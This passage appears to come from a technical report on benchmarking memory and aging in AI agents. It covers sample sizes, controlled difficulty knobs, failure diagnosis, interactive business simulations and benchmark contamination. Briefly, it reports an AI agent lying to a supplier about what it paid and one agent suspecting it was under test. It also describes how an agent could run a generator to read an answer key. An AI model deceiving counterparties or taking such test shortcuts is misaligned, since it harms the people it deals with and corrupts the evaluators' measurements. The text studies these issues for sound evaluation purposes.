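Suppose writing a history by hand costs 100 times as much as one run, and run noise has half the standard deviation of the interaction. The best plan is then five runs per history. With a generator, each new history is almost free, so the formula gives a number below one and the tester should run each history once. This is an advantage over a fixed dataset, whose users can repeat its histories but can't easily add more.

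To decide how many histories to use, the tester first chooses the smallest difference that would affect a decision, called δ here. A pilot with about six shared histories, spread over the scenarios, gives s_d, the standard deviation of the differences between the two systems. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, the number of histories is about

n = 8 × (s_d ÷ δ)² + 2

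If s_d is 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 20 histories, and detecting one of 0.05 takes 74. Three seeds are enough only when δ is several times s_d. For a gap like the one between Naive RAG and HippoRAG 2, the formula gives about 103 histories with no correlation, 53 with a correlation of 0.5, and 23 with a correlation of 0.8. An estimate of s_d from six pilot histories can easily be off by a factor of two, so a cautious tester will round the number of histories up generously.

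The tester should fix the number of seeds before looking at the main results. Adding seeds until a difference passes the 5% test produces false differences much more often than 5% of the time. Comparing many systems also requires a stricter test. The revised version's ten memory systems make 45 pairs for each model and each loss, and about two of those pairs would pass the 5% test by chance if all ten systems were equal.

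Repeated runs are worth paying for when there are no more histories to use, or when the tester wants to know how consistent an agent is. Running each system a second time on three or four of the histories, with the cache off, gives a first estimate of run noise. If the two runs differ about as much as runs on different histories do, the histories are not the main source of variation, and it matters little whether the remaining money goes to repeats or new histories.

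## Varying one cause of failure at a time

A comparison on shared histories can show that one memory system beats another without showing why. To find the cause of a failure, a tester can use a generator's pressure knobs to change one source of difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

### Pressure knobs and doses

The first version of AgingBench has eight knobs. Some only set the amount of text or the session in which a difficulty begins. These four bear most directly on the causes of aging:

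| Knob | Range | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of easily confused entries | 0 to 12 | Choosing the right entry over its lookalikes |
| Share of facts that change per session | 0 to 1 | Giving current values |
| Share of facts withdrawn per session | 0 to 1 | Leaving out withdrawn facts |
| Share of sessions with a task that needs earlier facts | 0 to 1 | Combining facts from several sessions |

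To test a setting in the generator, the tester raises it in steps and checks that the measure it targets gets steadily worse while the other measures stay the same. If all the measures get worse together, the setting may simply make the whole test harder, for instance by adding text.

The benchmark's preset difficulty levels can't be used to vary one cause of failure at a time. Moving from "light" to "heavy" adds lookalikes, increases the share of dependent tasks and triples the rate at which facts are withdrawn, so any of these could explain a lower score.

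### Adding lookalikes

In the first version, Zhu and colleagues tested gpt-4o-mini on the scenario about a company's project records, raising the number of confusable pairs from 0 to 12 with two seeds per setting. Interference resistance, the share of questions on which the agent picks the right entry over its lookalikes, fell from 1.0 to 0. Fidelity, the share of project decisions with at least one keyword still in memory, stayed within 0.07 of its starting value.

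A drop from perfect to zero is far too large to be explained by having only two seeds. The perfect starting score may be automatic, though, because an agent can't confuse an entry that has no lookalikes. The evidence that fidelity didn't change is weaker. With two seeds, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected, and fidelity is a lenient measure because a single surviving keyword is enough.

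The same knob also disturbed budget tracking in the lifestyle scenario, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that it "moves interference, and little else". Their conclusion fits the project scenario better than the lifestyle one, where a $450 travel budget competes with a $309 dining budget. An agent that starts from the wrong amount will also get the later balances wrong, so interference may have caused the budget errors. The size of the effect is unclear because errors on running totals vary so much between seeds.

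Some spillover of this kind is useful to know about because users of the memory system would have the same problem. For example, a 300-word summary that has to cover twelve more pairs has less room for everything else. But spillover from badly written questions is a fault in the test. To tell them apart, the tester can give the model the relevant facts directly. If its answers still get worse as the knob goes up, the questions have probably become harder.

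Zhu and colleagues also looked at questions that combine facts from different sessions. In the multi-domain scenario, accuracy was 0.84 when the facts came from sessions one apart and 0.33 when they came from sessions eight apart. Raising the share of dependent tasks made the decline steeper. However, the distance between the facts changes together with the age of the oldest one, because facts one session apart can all be recent, but a question spanning eight sessions must include a fact at least eight sessions old. A cleaner test would keep the oldest fact's age constant and move only the newer fact.

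### Separating lookalikes from length

A setting that adds entries usually adds text as well. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, separated the two effects in a simpler experiment. They gave models one long list of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", and asked for the latest value in each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number doubled. Accuracy still fell when they held the total length constant and increased only the interference, so length alone can't explain the decline.

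The order of the updates mattered too. Accuracy declined gradually when updates to different categories were randomly mixed, but when they came in strict sequence, it stayed almost perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may have much higher thresholds. Still, the experiment shows that the number of updates doesn't fully define a dose, so a generator also has to control how they are arranged.

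Settings that can be varied separately may still test the same weakness. Wang and Sun found similar declines when models had to track more categories or longer values, and suggest that all three changes use up a single capacity. But whether the competing entry comes before or after the target does seem to matter. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that, in every one, old values impaired recall of new values more than new values impaired recall of old ones. A model's resistance to one kind of interference correlated only weakly with its resistance to the other.

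This supports testing the two directions separately, as the revised AgingBench does. Its Lookup questions place competitors after the right answer, and its Update questions place outdated values before it. A system's score on one would poorly predict its score on the other.

### Changing one fact up to 30 times

In the first version, the length of a version chain can be set to at most four. In the revised version, Zhu and colleagues tested longer chains, in which a fact had 6 to 30 versions by session 200. They asked for the fact's current value and, in the full-context condition, also for its number of versions.

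| Accuracy at session 200 | 6 versions | 30 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current value, simple retrieval | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Current value, full context | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Number of versions, full context | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Accuracy on the control questions, about facts that never changed, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. The systems could therefore still find and report a fact after 200 sessions, so the age of the history was not the main reason for the failures.

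The generator also reuses the same content at every dose. If the 6-version histories concerned gym memberships and the 30-version ones concerned office software, the subject could explain a difference in results. Reusing the content rules this out and makes the comparison more precise for the same reason that statistical pairing does.

The current value is usually more recent at the higher dose, which is hard to avoid. If the changes are evenly spaced, a fact with 6 versions changes about every 33 sessions, and a fact with 30 versions changes about every 7. This recency should make the question easier, if anything, so it can't explain the decline.

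Most of the loss in simple retrieval may come from a limit on how many entries the search returns, the same problem as with the coworking space's 40 names. If the search returns ten matches regardless of date, it finds all 6 versions at the lower dose, but at the higher dose it includes the current value only about 33% of the time, close to the measured 0.32. Ten is an assumption, and other settings could give a similar result. If the limit is the cause, a search that takes dates into account should recover most of the loss, and a better model would barely help.

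Full context has no such limit, because every version is in the prompt. The model usually found the latest version but almost never counted 30 versions correctly. Missing even one version makes the count wrong. If the model missed each version independently, its accuracy of 0.92 at 6 versions would imply a miss rate of about 1.4% per version, which would give an accuracy of 0.66 at 30 versions. The measured accuracy of 0.06 implies a miss rate of about 9%, so with 30 versions the model had more versions to miss and was also more likely to miss each one.

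The full-context test used only two timelines per scenario, 12 in all, while the simple-retrieval test used all 116. The collapse in counting is too large for the small sample to matter, but the drop in current-value accuracy from 0.94 to 0.83 is less certain.

### Replacing the model that writes the memory

Maintenance is an event, so the tester can usually vary only whether it happens. The obvious way to measure its effect is to compare scores before and after. In the first version's multi-domain scenario, Zhu and colleagues cleared the agent's history and compared recall over two sessions before the event and two after. The change in recall ranged from a loss of 0.50 ± 0.10 for Gemma 4 to a gain of 0.21 ± 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, both with the careful summarising prompt.

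Surprisingly, the agent's recall improved after its history was cleared. Clearing the history may have removed clutter that was confusing the model, or the later sessions may have had easier questions. The before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can the spread between seeds, because a schedule that puts easier questions after the clearing would do so under every seed.

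Ordinary decline causes the opposite error, because it can make a harmless event look damaging.

In the programming scenario, the event also changes the task, because some of the right answers change when the project moves its notes from files to a database in session 8. Recall fell by 0.10 to 0.21 for the four Claude models and rose by 0.18 for GPT-4o in OpenHands. These figures combine any damage to memory with the difficulty of the new material.

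The revised version runs two copies of the same agent through the same timeline of sessions and questions. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replace the model that writes the memory in only one copy. Ordinary decline and changes in difficulty affect both copies, so subtracting one copy's loss from the other's largely removes those effects. For example, if an untouched Qwen3-8B also gained 0.21, the tester would know that clearing the history had achieved nothing.

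The same model *reads* the memory and answers the questions in both copies. A weaker model could fail to use a good memory, and its errors would look like damage to what was stored.

When gpt-4o-mini took over writing notes from gpt-6-luna, the agent that manages its own notes lost an extra 18% of its stored facts on average. The new model may have damaged old notes while rewriting them, or recorded new facts badly. Scoring facts from before and after session 30 separately would show which. If most of the lost facts are old, an operator could protect the existing notes from rewriting, but if most are new, the operator needs a model that records facts better.

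Two more runs would make the test more informative. In a dummy replacement, the tester would keep the same model but collect fresh replies, to measure how far two copies drift apart by chance. The tester could also replace a weaker model with a stronger one, because a result from one downgrade does not show that changing models is harmful in general.

### Three ways to ask the same question

Dose tests and paired events change the conditions the agent faces. To find out which part of the memory system failed, Zhu and colleagues instead replace parts of the agent and ask the same question under three conditions:

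- **As deployed.** The agent uses its own memory and its own search.
- **Perfect retrieval.** The tester finds the relevant facts in the agent's own memory, if they are there, and puts them in the prompt.
- **Perfect evidence.** The tester puts the correct facts in the prompt, whether or not the agent stored them.

If A1, A2 and A3 are the accuracies under these conditions, in that order, the losses are:

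```
retrieval loss = A2 − A1
writing loss   = A3 − A2
use loss       = 1 − A3
```

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 as deployed, 0.55 with perfect retrieval and 0.90 with perfect evidence. The retrieval loss is 0.15, the writing loss is 0.35 and the use loss is 0.10, which add up to the total error of 0.60. Better search could recover at most 0.15, so the owner should probably first work on what the agent writes down.

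The calculation assumes that accuracy never falls when the tester provides more help, but sometimes it does. In one run, a small DeepSeek model included the user's required values in 70% of its replies with perfect retrieval but only 30% in the third condition. Subtracting gives a writing loss of −0.40, which is meaningless. The tester had supplied the whole uncompressed history in that run instead of just the necessary facts, so the extra text may have caused the drop. Zhu and colleagues report such cases as anomalies and don't divide the error among stages.

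The second condition is also meaningless for systems with nothing to retrieve, such as those whose whole memory is one summary that always goes into the prompt. For these, the tester has to report the writing and retrieval losses as one figure. The method doesn't suit products such as Claude Code and OpenHands either, because they write and search inside a loop whose steps the tester can't separate.

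Perfect retrieval supplies missing entries and removes wrong ones, but the subtraction also assumes that removing wrong entries has no effect. Suppose the search returns both the $309 dining budget and the $450 travel budget, and the model picks $450. With only the $309 in the prompt, it answers correctly, so the subtraction counts the error as a retrieval loss even though the search found the right entry.

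*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) would classify the same error differently. It uses a language model to judge each failure, and it counts a wrong answer as a failure of use if at least one relevant memory reached the answering model. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even though both methods use the word "retrieval".

This borderline case could be common. *MemTrace* (2026) took failed questions whose evidence a simple search could reach and tested whether the model could answer them when given that evidence explicitly. It concludes that unreachable evidence does not cause most errors. A tester who finds a large retrieval loss should therefore check what the search returned before replacing the search, since removing distracting entries may be enough.

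The three conditions can also miss a second fault when two occur together. If a fact is missing from memory, perfect evidence can help but perfect retrieval can't, so the failure is attributed to how the agent writes to memory. But the agent's search might also have failed to find the fact if it had been there, in which case repairing the writing alone would leave the answer wrong. A fourth condition, with a perfect memory and the agent's own search, would reveal the search fault.

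Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the losses only as a guide to the stage where a repair is most likely to help. They do not claim to have identified a unique cause or an exact division of the blame.

The link between these stages and the four aging mechanisms is even looser, and a test of one mechanism may cause failures at a stage other than the one paired with it. AgingBench's documentation pairs compression with writing, interference with retrieval, and revision with use, and describes the research scenario as mainly a test of compression. Yet in the first version's diagnosis, most of the errors in that scenario were failures of use.

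### StarlingBank: one wrong answer, two reasons

A case study in the revised version, about StarlingBank, shows what the diagnosis adds. Six memory systems give the same wrong answer to the same question. An ordinary benchmark would score all six as wrong and treat them alike. The three conditions trace the failures to two different stages. (The text of the case study mentions three stages, but its table lists two.)

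For a single question, each accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the subtraction reduces to a pattern of right and wrong answers:

| As deployed | Perfect retrieval | Perfect evidence | Where the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Retrieval |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Writing |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Use |

All six systems have "wrong" in the first column, but they differ in the other two, which show what repair each one needs. A system with the first pattern already has the fact in memory, so its owner can keep the memory and improve the search. With the second pattern, the fact is not in memory and no search can find it, so the owner has to change what the system records and restore the fact from somewhere else. With the third, improving the search or what the system records would waste effort.

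Six systems gave the same wrong answer, which also suggests that the same competing entry misled them all. This can happen whether the right fact is missing or just ranks too low in the search, because the competing entry is the next best match in both cases. A wrong answer alone is therefore poor evidence of what caused it.

The case shows that identical errors can need different repairs. But it covers only one question, which a hosted model might answer differently on another day. To learn how often identical errors need different repairs, the tester needs the average losses over many questions and timelines.

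### What careful editing of a fixed dataset can do

Several of these tests don't need a generator. The three diagnostic conditions need only a record of which passages contain the evidence for each question, and a person can add that to an existing dataset. A tester could also replace the writing model halfway through LoCoMo's 35 sessions and compare the result with a run that keeps the original model.

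Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) built the five small datasets in *MemFail* to vary one difficulty at a time. They used language models to help create the datasets and checked every item by hand. One dataset tests whether a memory system keeps a fact together with its condition, for example that Sylas draws elaborate maps only after a negotiation. The easy version states the whole rule in one sentence, while the hard version spreads it over three separate sentences. Other datasets vary the number of facts in a chain or the number of preferences the system must remember together.

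The easy and hard versions use the same characters and conditions, so Garg and colleagues attribute any gap between them to the way the rule is spread out. But the hard essays are also about 45% longer, and a different language model wrote them. More importantly, the correct answer is "no" for 68 of the 100 easy questions and 51 of the 100 hard ones, so a system that remembered nothing and always answered "no" would score 17 points lower on the hard version.

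An editor could fix this by giving both versions of each item the same question and answer. The chain questions could be matched similarly. *MemFail* has 31 questions with chains of two facts, 32 with three and 29 with four, all about different subjects. Asking about two-fact and three-fact sections of the four-fact chains as well would let the tester compare all three chain lengths on the same content.

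Garg and colleagues locate failures by having a language model inspect what the system stored and retrieved for each question. On 100 hand-graded examples, it agreed with people about the type of error 98.4% of the time. This inspection uses fewer resources than running extra conditions, and it can show that the answering model received the right entry along with a wrong one. Finding out whether the answering model would have been correct with better evidence still requires asking it again with that evidence.

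Editing becomes impractical when the doses are large and the histories long. Raising one fact from 6 versions to 30 means writing 24 new statements and placing them in the right sessions. Doing this for eight facts in each of 12 histories takes 2,304 insertions. The editor also has to correct the answer key at every checkpoint and make sure no new statement contradicts an old one. Most people would write a program to do this, which would itself be a small generator.

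## Simulations in which the agent's actions change what happens next

A generator like AgingBench's writes the whole history before the agent reads any of it. If the agent gives the wrong dining budget in session 4, the user carries on in session 5 as if nothing had happened. Every system therefore faces the same events, which makes paired comparisons possible, but an agent's mistakes have no effect on later events.

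An interactive simulation keeps a model of a small world and updates it after each action, so later events depend on what the agent did. Suppose an agent runs a shop and forgets to reorder drinks on Monday. By Thursday the shelf is empty and the shop is losing sales, and by the end of the month the agent may be unable to afford a large order that qualifies for a discount. Most tests of conversational memory don't work this way. *MemGym* (2026), which is itself interactive, classes LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two similar benchmarks as non-interactive.

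In an interactive simulation, a seed can fix only the randomness that comes from outside the agent. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 vending machines over 180 days. The number of customers at a machine depends partly on a random daily shock and partly on the agent's stock and prices. In a machine that is a quarter full, for example, each product attracts customers half as strongly as it would in a full one. A seed can fix the shocks, but two agents will see different sales as soon as they stock or price their machines differently. They will also learn different things, because agents never see the sales they missed.

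### One extra order

Runs can also diverge, regardless of how good the agent's decisions are, when unrelated events share one stream of random numbers. Suppose a simulated shop uses the same stream for customers and delivery times, and the seed produces 0.62, 0.15, 0.88, 0.41 and 0.73. Each day, the program multiplies the next number by 20 and rounds down to get the number of customers. Whenever the agent places an order, the program uses the next number to choose a delivery time of one to five days.

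Agents A and B run the shop with the same seed and make the same decisions, except that B orders a box of paper bags at the end of day 1. The bags have no effect on sales.

| Random number | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Day 1: 12 customers | Day 1: 12 customers |
| 0.15 | Day 2: 3 customers | Bags arrive after 1 day |
| 0.88 | Day 3: 17 customers | Day 2: 17 customers |
| 0.41 | Day 4: 8 customers | Day 3: 8 customers |
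| 0.73 | Day 5: 14 customers | Day 4: 14 customers |

After four days, A has had 40 customers and B has had 51. B leads only because the bags used up the random number that would have given it a quiet second day, so the lead doesn't show that B is the better shopkeeper. On every later day, too, the two shops get different random numbers.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in simulations of epidemics. In their example, a vaccine does nothing, but the program still draws a number to check whether it protected each person, and these extra draws change who infects whom afterwards. Averages over many seeds remain valid, because these changes help as often as they hurt, but the modeller can no longer compare two runs with the same seed. The fault can also occur without an extra event, since some methods of drawing from a distribution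 use more random numbers at some settings than at others, so a price change could be enough to cause it in a simulated shop.

A simple repair is to give customers and deliveries separate streams. Both agents then get 12, 3, 17 and 8 customers. But B's extra order still shifts the delivery times of all its later orders, because those share a stream. Buffalo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

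```
one stream:        customers on day 3 = next number
separate streams:  customers on day 3 = next number in the demand stream
named events:      customers on day 3 = number(seed, "demand", day 3)
                   delivery time      = number(seed, "delivery", supplier, date)
```

Now ordering the bags affects only their own delivery. The designer still has to choose the names carefully, because if the program named a delivery "the agent's fifth order" instead of using the supplier and date, one extra order would shift the deliveries again.

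Testers can easily check any simulator using the same idea as the useless vaccine. They run the simulation with and without an action that should have no effect, such as ordering the bags, and check whether anything else changes. If so, the random numbers in the two runs are out of step. Even if nothing changes, the simulator may still have this fault in a part the test didn't reach.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found that matching the random numbers across the simulations being compared reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision, in some applications by more than ten times. The reduction is probably smaller for AI agents, because two agents may differ in hundreds of decisions over a simulated year, whereas an epidemic modeller usually changes only one policy.

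### Named seeds in MASEval

MASEval, a software library for running agent benchmarks, already derives seeds from names. According to its *Seeding for Reproducibility*, the tester chooses one global seed, and the library calculates a separate seed for each component from its path, such as "environment/tools/weather" or "agents/orchestrator". For a given global seed, the same path always gives the same seed, so adding a new tool doesn't change the weather tool's seed.

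These paths separate components but not the events within them. If a component takes all its numbers from one stream, an extra draw will still shift the later ones. A tester could get the finer separation by adding the day to the path, as in "environment/demand/day-3".

The "per_repetition" option controls which seeds change when the tester repeats a task. To measure how consistently an agent runs one shop, the tester would keep the environment's seed constant and let the agent's seed change. By default, every seed changes, so a tester who forgets this gets a new shop each time and may mistake differences between shops for inconsistency in the agent.

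The agent's seed works only if the model's provider accepts one. According to MASEval, OpenAI accepts seeds without guaranteeing identical replies, and Anthropic doesn't accept them. MASEval stops with an error if a tester sets a seed for an Anthropic model. This is better than ignoring the seed, because the results file would otherwise list a seed that had no effect.

### Vending-Bench 2, YC-Bench and AMemGym

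Several benchmarks simulate months of running a business. The longest is probably *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which an agent manages a startup for 500 days. Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench each simulate a year in business, while AMemGym simulates long conversations with a user whose circumstances change.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | AMemGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Starting money and rules; results are by run, not by seed | Starting company and market, from a seed | User's changing facts, questions and opening lines |
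| Length | 3,000–6,000 messages | Hundreds of turns | About 47 sessions per user |
| Repetition | 5 or 6 runs per model | 3 seeds per model | 20 users; 5 runs for four models |
| Spread | ±$373 to ±$2,094 in the top ten | 14 of 36 runs bankrupt | ±0.003 to ±0.010 in memory score |
| Main score | Money after a year | Money after a year | Accuracy, measured after every period |

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates by email, and pays a $2 daily fee. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an average final balance of $15,515 ± $1,074, Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 ± $2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937 ± $1,181.

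The two Claude models are indistinguishable. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is convincing, at about four standard errors, if the "±" is the standard deviation of five runs. If the "±" is already a standard error, the lead is only 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level with so few runs.

The final balance measures much more than memory. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra, and forgetting is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was taking a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that it placed only small orders and so never got wholesale prices. Paying more for stock lowered its balance even if it remembered everything.

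In YC-Bench, the agent runs a startup with $200,000, eight employees and six clients, about a third of whom give it far more work than agreed. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it has to record the names of bad clients in its notes. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three seeds each. The simulation's rules are deterministic, so the same actions in the same starting world should give the same result.

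Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million, just ahead of GLM-5 with $1.21 million. But Opus ended with $750,000 on one seed, so its other two runs must have averaged about $1.53 million. The $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is too small to be meaningful when runs differ that much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000, but two of its three runs went bankrupt, so the third must have ended with roughly $310,000, and none of the three was close to the average.

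With only one run per seed, the results can't separate the effect of the starting world from the model's own variation.

### Getting poorer is not the same as aging

Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench both plot the agent's money over time. These curves look like aging curves, but they can fall or flatten even if the agent remembers perfectly. For example, sales in Vending-Bench 2 depend on the season and the weather.

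YC-Bench has a stronger effect of this kind because early success makes later work easier. Completing tasks for a client builds trust, which can eventually halve the work that client's tasks require. The gap between two agents' results will therefore grow every month, even if each agent's decisions stay as good as they were in January. Success can also make the test harder. In its weakest run, Opus failed nine tasks in the second half of the year, which He and colleagues attribute to the harder tasks that its reputation had unlocked.

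The agents' notes are better evidence. On turn 7, Sonnet wrote down a rule to take one task at a time, then accepted four on turn 8, which is much too soon to be aging. Later in the run, its notes still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. This looks like the revision aging described earlier, although one stale figure doesn't establish a trend.

To test for aging more directly, a tester could make two copies of the simulated company halfway through the year. The old agent would continue in one copy with its own notes, while a new agent would take over the other with an accurate handover document. If the new agent did consistently better, the old agent's notes or accumulated context would be the likely problem.

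*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how agents degrade over long use. It tests each model with the same ten questions about each user at 11 points in the history, and the correct answers can change as the user's life does. It then compares the model's score with the score it gets when given the relevant facts directly. Most models fell below half of that level as the history grew, and some ended up no better than random guessing. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

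AMemGym's small spread reflects run noise alone, because the repeated runs used the same 20 users.

### Users played by a language model

In AMemGym, a second language model, gpt-4.1, plays the user in conversations with the agent. A scenario generator's seed doesn't control the randomness in that model's replies. Caching replies doesn't help much, because any change in the agent's wording gives the simulated user a new prompt with no saved reply.

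The larger danger is that the simulated user departs from the script. If the answer key lists a $309 dining budget but the user says $350, an agent that correctly remembers $350 will be marked wrong.

Cheng and colleagues limit this by writing the first line of every session in advance and putting the important facts there. The user model generates only the rest. Human checkers scored the opening lines at 99.1% for conveying the facts clearly and the conversations at 99.2% for staying consistent with them.

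Even 99.2% leaves some errors in a long history. The checkers made 748 judgements on 40 sessions, so the remaining 0.8% is about six serious contradictions, or twice as many minor ones. At that rate, one user's 47 sessions would contain about seven serious contradictions. Such contradictions affect all the systems under test, but unequally, because each system has its own conversation with the user.

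Replacing gpt-4.1 with deepseek-v3 as the simulated user made little difference to the results, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on the choice of model. But both models worked from the same opening lines, so the comparison gives little evidence of how a simulated user with more freedom would behave.

### When the extra realism is worth it

Cheng and colleagues also measured how using prewritten conversations changes the results. They tested ten memory configurations, all with gpt-4.1-mini, both in live conversation and on transcripts of gpt-4.1 talking to the same users. Nine of the ten ranked differently in the two tests. The best configuration in live conversation scored 0.291, but on the transcripts it scored 0.253 and came fourth.

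Many of these changes in rank are trivial, since the top two configurations on the transcripts were only 0.002 apart. But the drop from 0.291 to 0.253 is probably real, because repeated runs of plain models varied by at most 0.010, and another published result for what appears to be the same configuration is 0.296. The two methods agreed better when Cheng and colleagues compared plain models instead of memory configurations, though gemini-2.5-flash-lite still fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

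AgingBench's background conversations contain assistant replies that the tested agent didn't write, and a memory system may cope better or worse with its own agent's replies. The AMemGym results suggest that prewritten histories are adequate for most comparisons between models, but that someone tuning a memory system should confirm the final choice in live conversation.

Live conversation makes the comparison between models less even, however. In AMemGym, the users and opening lines were the same for every model, but the average history ranged from 60,000 to 140,000 tokens because models that write longer replies build up longer histories. Long-winded models would have the same disadvantage in real use, but the difference means that the models were not all tested over the same length.

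Interactive simulations can also reveal failures that a prewritten history cannot, because a prewritten history moves on to the next session whatever the agent does. In the original *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that every model had some runs in which its behavior broke down. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then descend into a long "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The failures didn't cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so a full window was apparently not the cause, though poor notes could still have contributed.

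An agent's lies can also have lasting effects. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price. The final balance doesn't separate money earned this way from other money, so testers who care about honesty also have to read the emails.

A bank balance is easy to score, but when a task has many acceptable solutions, an automatic check can reject a good one. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts at web and desktop tasks that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. Usually the checker had rejected a valid result, and in the other cases the task was broken. Prewritten histories with one correct answer per question largely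 avoid the problem of rejecting valid results.

Cost may be the biggest practical difference. One simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Eighteen runs with Opus 5.5 would cost about $8,600, compared with at most $18 for the 18 timelines in the revised AgingBench. Interactive tests therefore tend to have few runs, even though compounding errors make each run less predictable and the loss of pairing makes every comparison less precise.

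A tester can recover some of the pairing by starting both systems from the same saved checkpoint of the simulated world, with named random events. Their situations are identical at first and diverge only as their actions differ, so the first few simulated days give the cleanest comparison.

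## Contamination of fixed datasets and of generators

Every measurement so far depends on the assumption that the model first sees the test history in session 1. If the model has already seen the answers, it can give them without remembering anything from the sessions. Contamination is a model's exposure to test items, their answers or the rules behind them, before or during the test.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents on generated tasks, states that giving each seed its own scenario prevents memorisation. A new seed does stop a model from reciting answers to old scenarios, but the model can still learn whatever the generator does under every seed.

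### Four kinds of exposure

| Exposure to | Example | Does a new seed help? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items | The training data included the history with the $309 dining budget | Yes |
| Answers online during the test | The agent searches the web and finds the answer key | Yes, until someone publishes the new key |
| Templates and rules | Similar histories taught the model what kinds of facts the questions ask about | No |
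| The generator's code and seeds | A developer runs the public code with the test's seeds and trains on the output | Only if the new seed is secret |

Models are often exposed to exact items by accident, because developers collect training text from the public web, but someone has to run the generator deliberately to get items from its code. If a tester leaves the generator in the folder where Claude Code is working, the agent itself can run it with the right seed during the test and open the answer key.

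Exposure alone doesn't make a score wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three events: the test makes a shortcut available, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. They measure the damage as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The difference is zero for an agent that opens the answer key but ignores it. Similarly, a model may have read the $309 history in training and retained nothing. The paper's list of shortcuts to check for includes predictable structure in a generator.

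### Memorised items, from GSM8K to SWE-bench Verified

One way to detect memorised items is to write new ones of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a widely used public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, called GSM1k, while the leading models showed little difference. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests some had partly memorised it.

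The same year, researchers at Apple used a cheaper method for GSM-Symbolic, turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and producing 50 versions of the set with different names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, but chance alone could produce that spread. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores can easily be 18 points apart. Better evidence of contamination is that most models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems, although the original numbers may also have been easier to work with.

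SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, is an important recent case of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because many of its tests reject correct solutions and because some of the problems and solutions appeared in models' training data.

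OpenAI based the first reason on a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

The two reasons are connected, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if none can be solved without inside knowledge, a solver that lacks it can score at most 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only" that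 the description does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, solution and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A separate model judged how much task-specific information the three models revealed, and OpenAI also checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for another task from a fragment of its description.

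The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence because the model quoted, word for word, several lines of code and a comment that the fix deleted. These lines were in Astropy before the fix, so a model could know them without having seen the solution. OpenAI also does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce. The probe establishes that all three models had seen some of the material, but the 31 nearly impossible problems are a better guide to how much that exposure changed scores.

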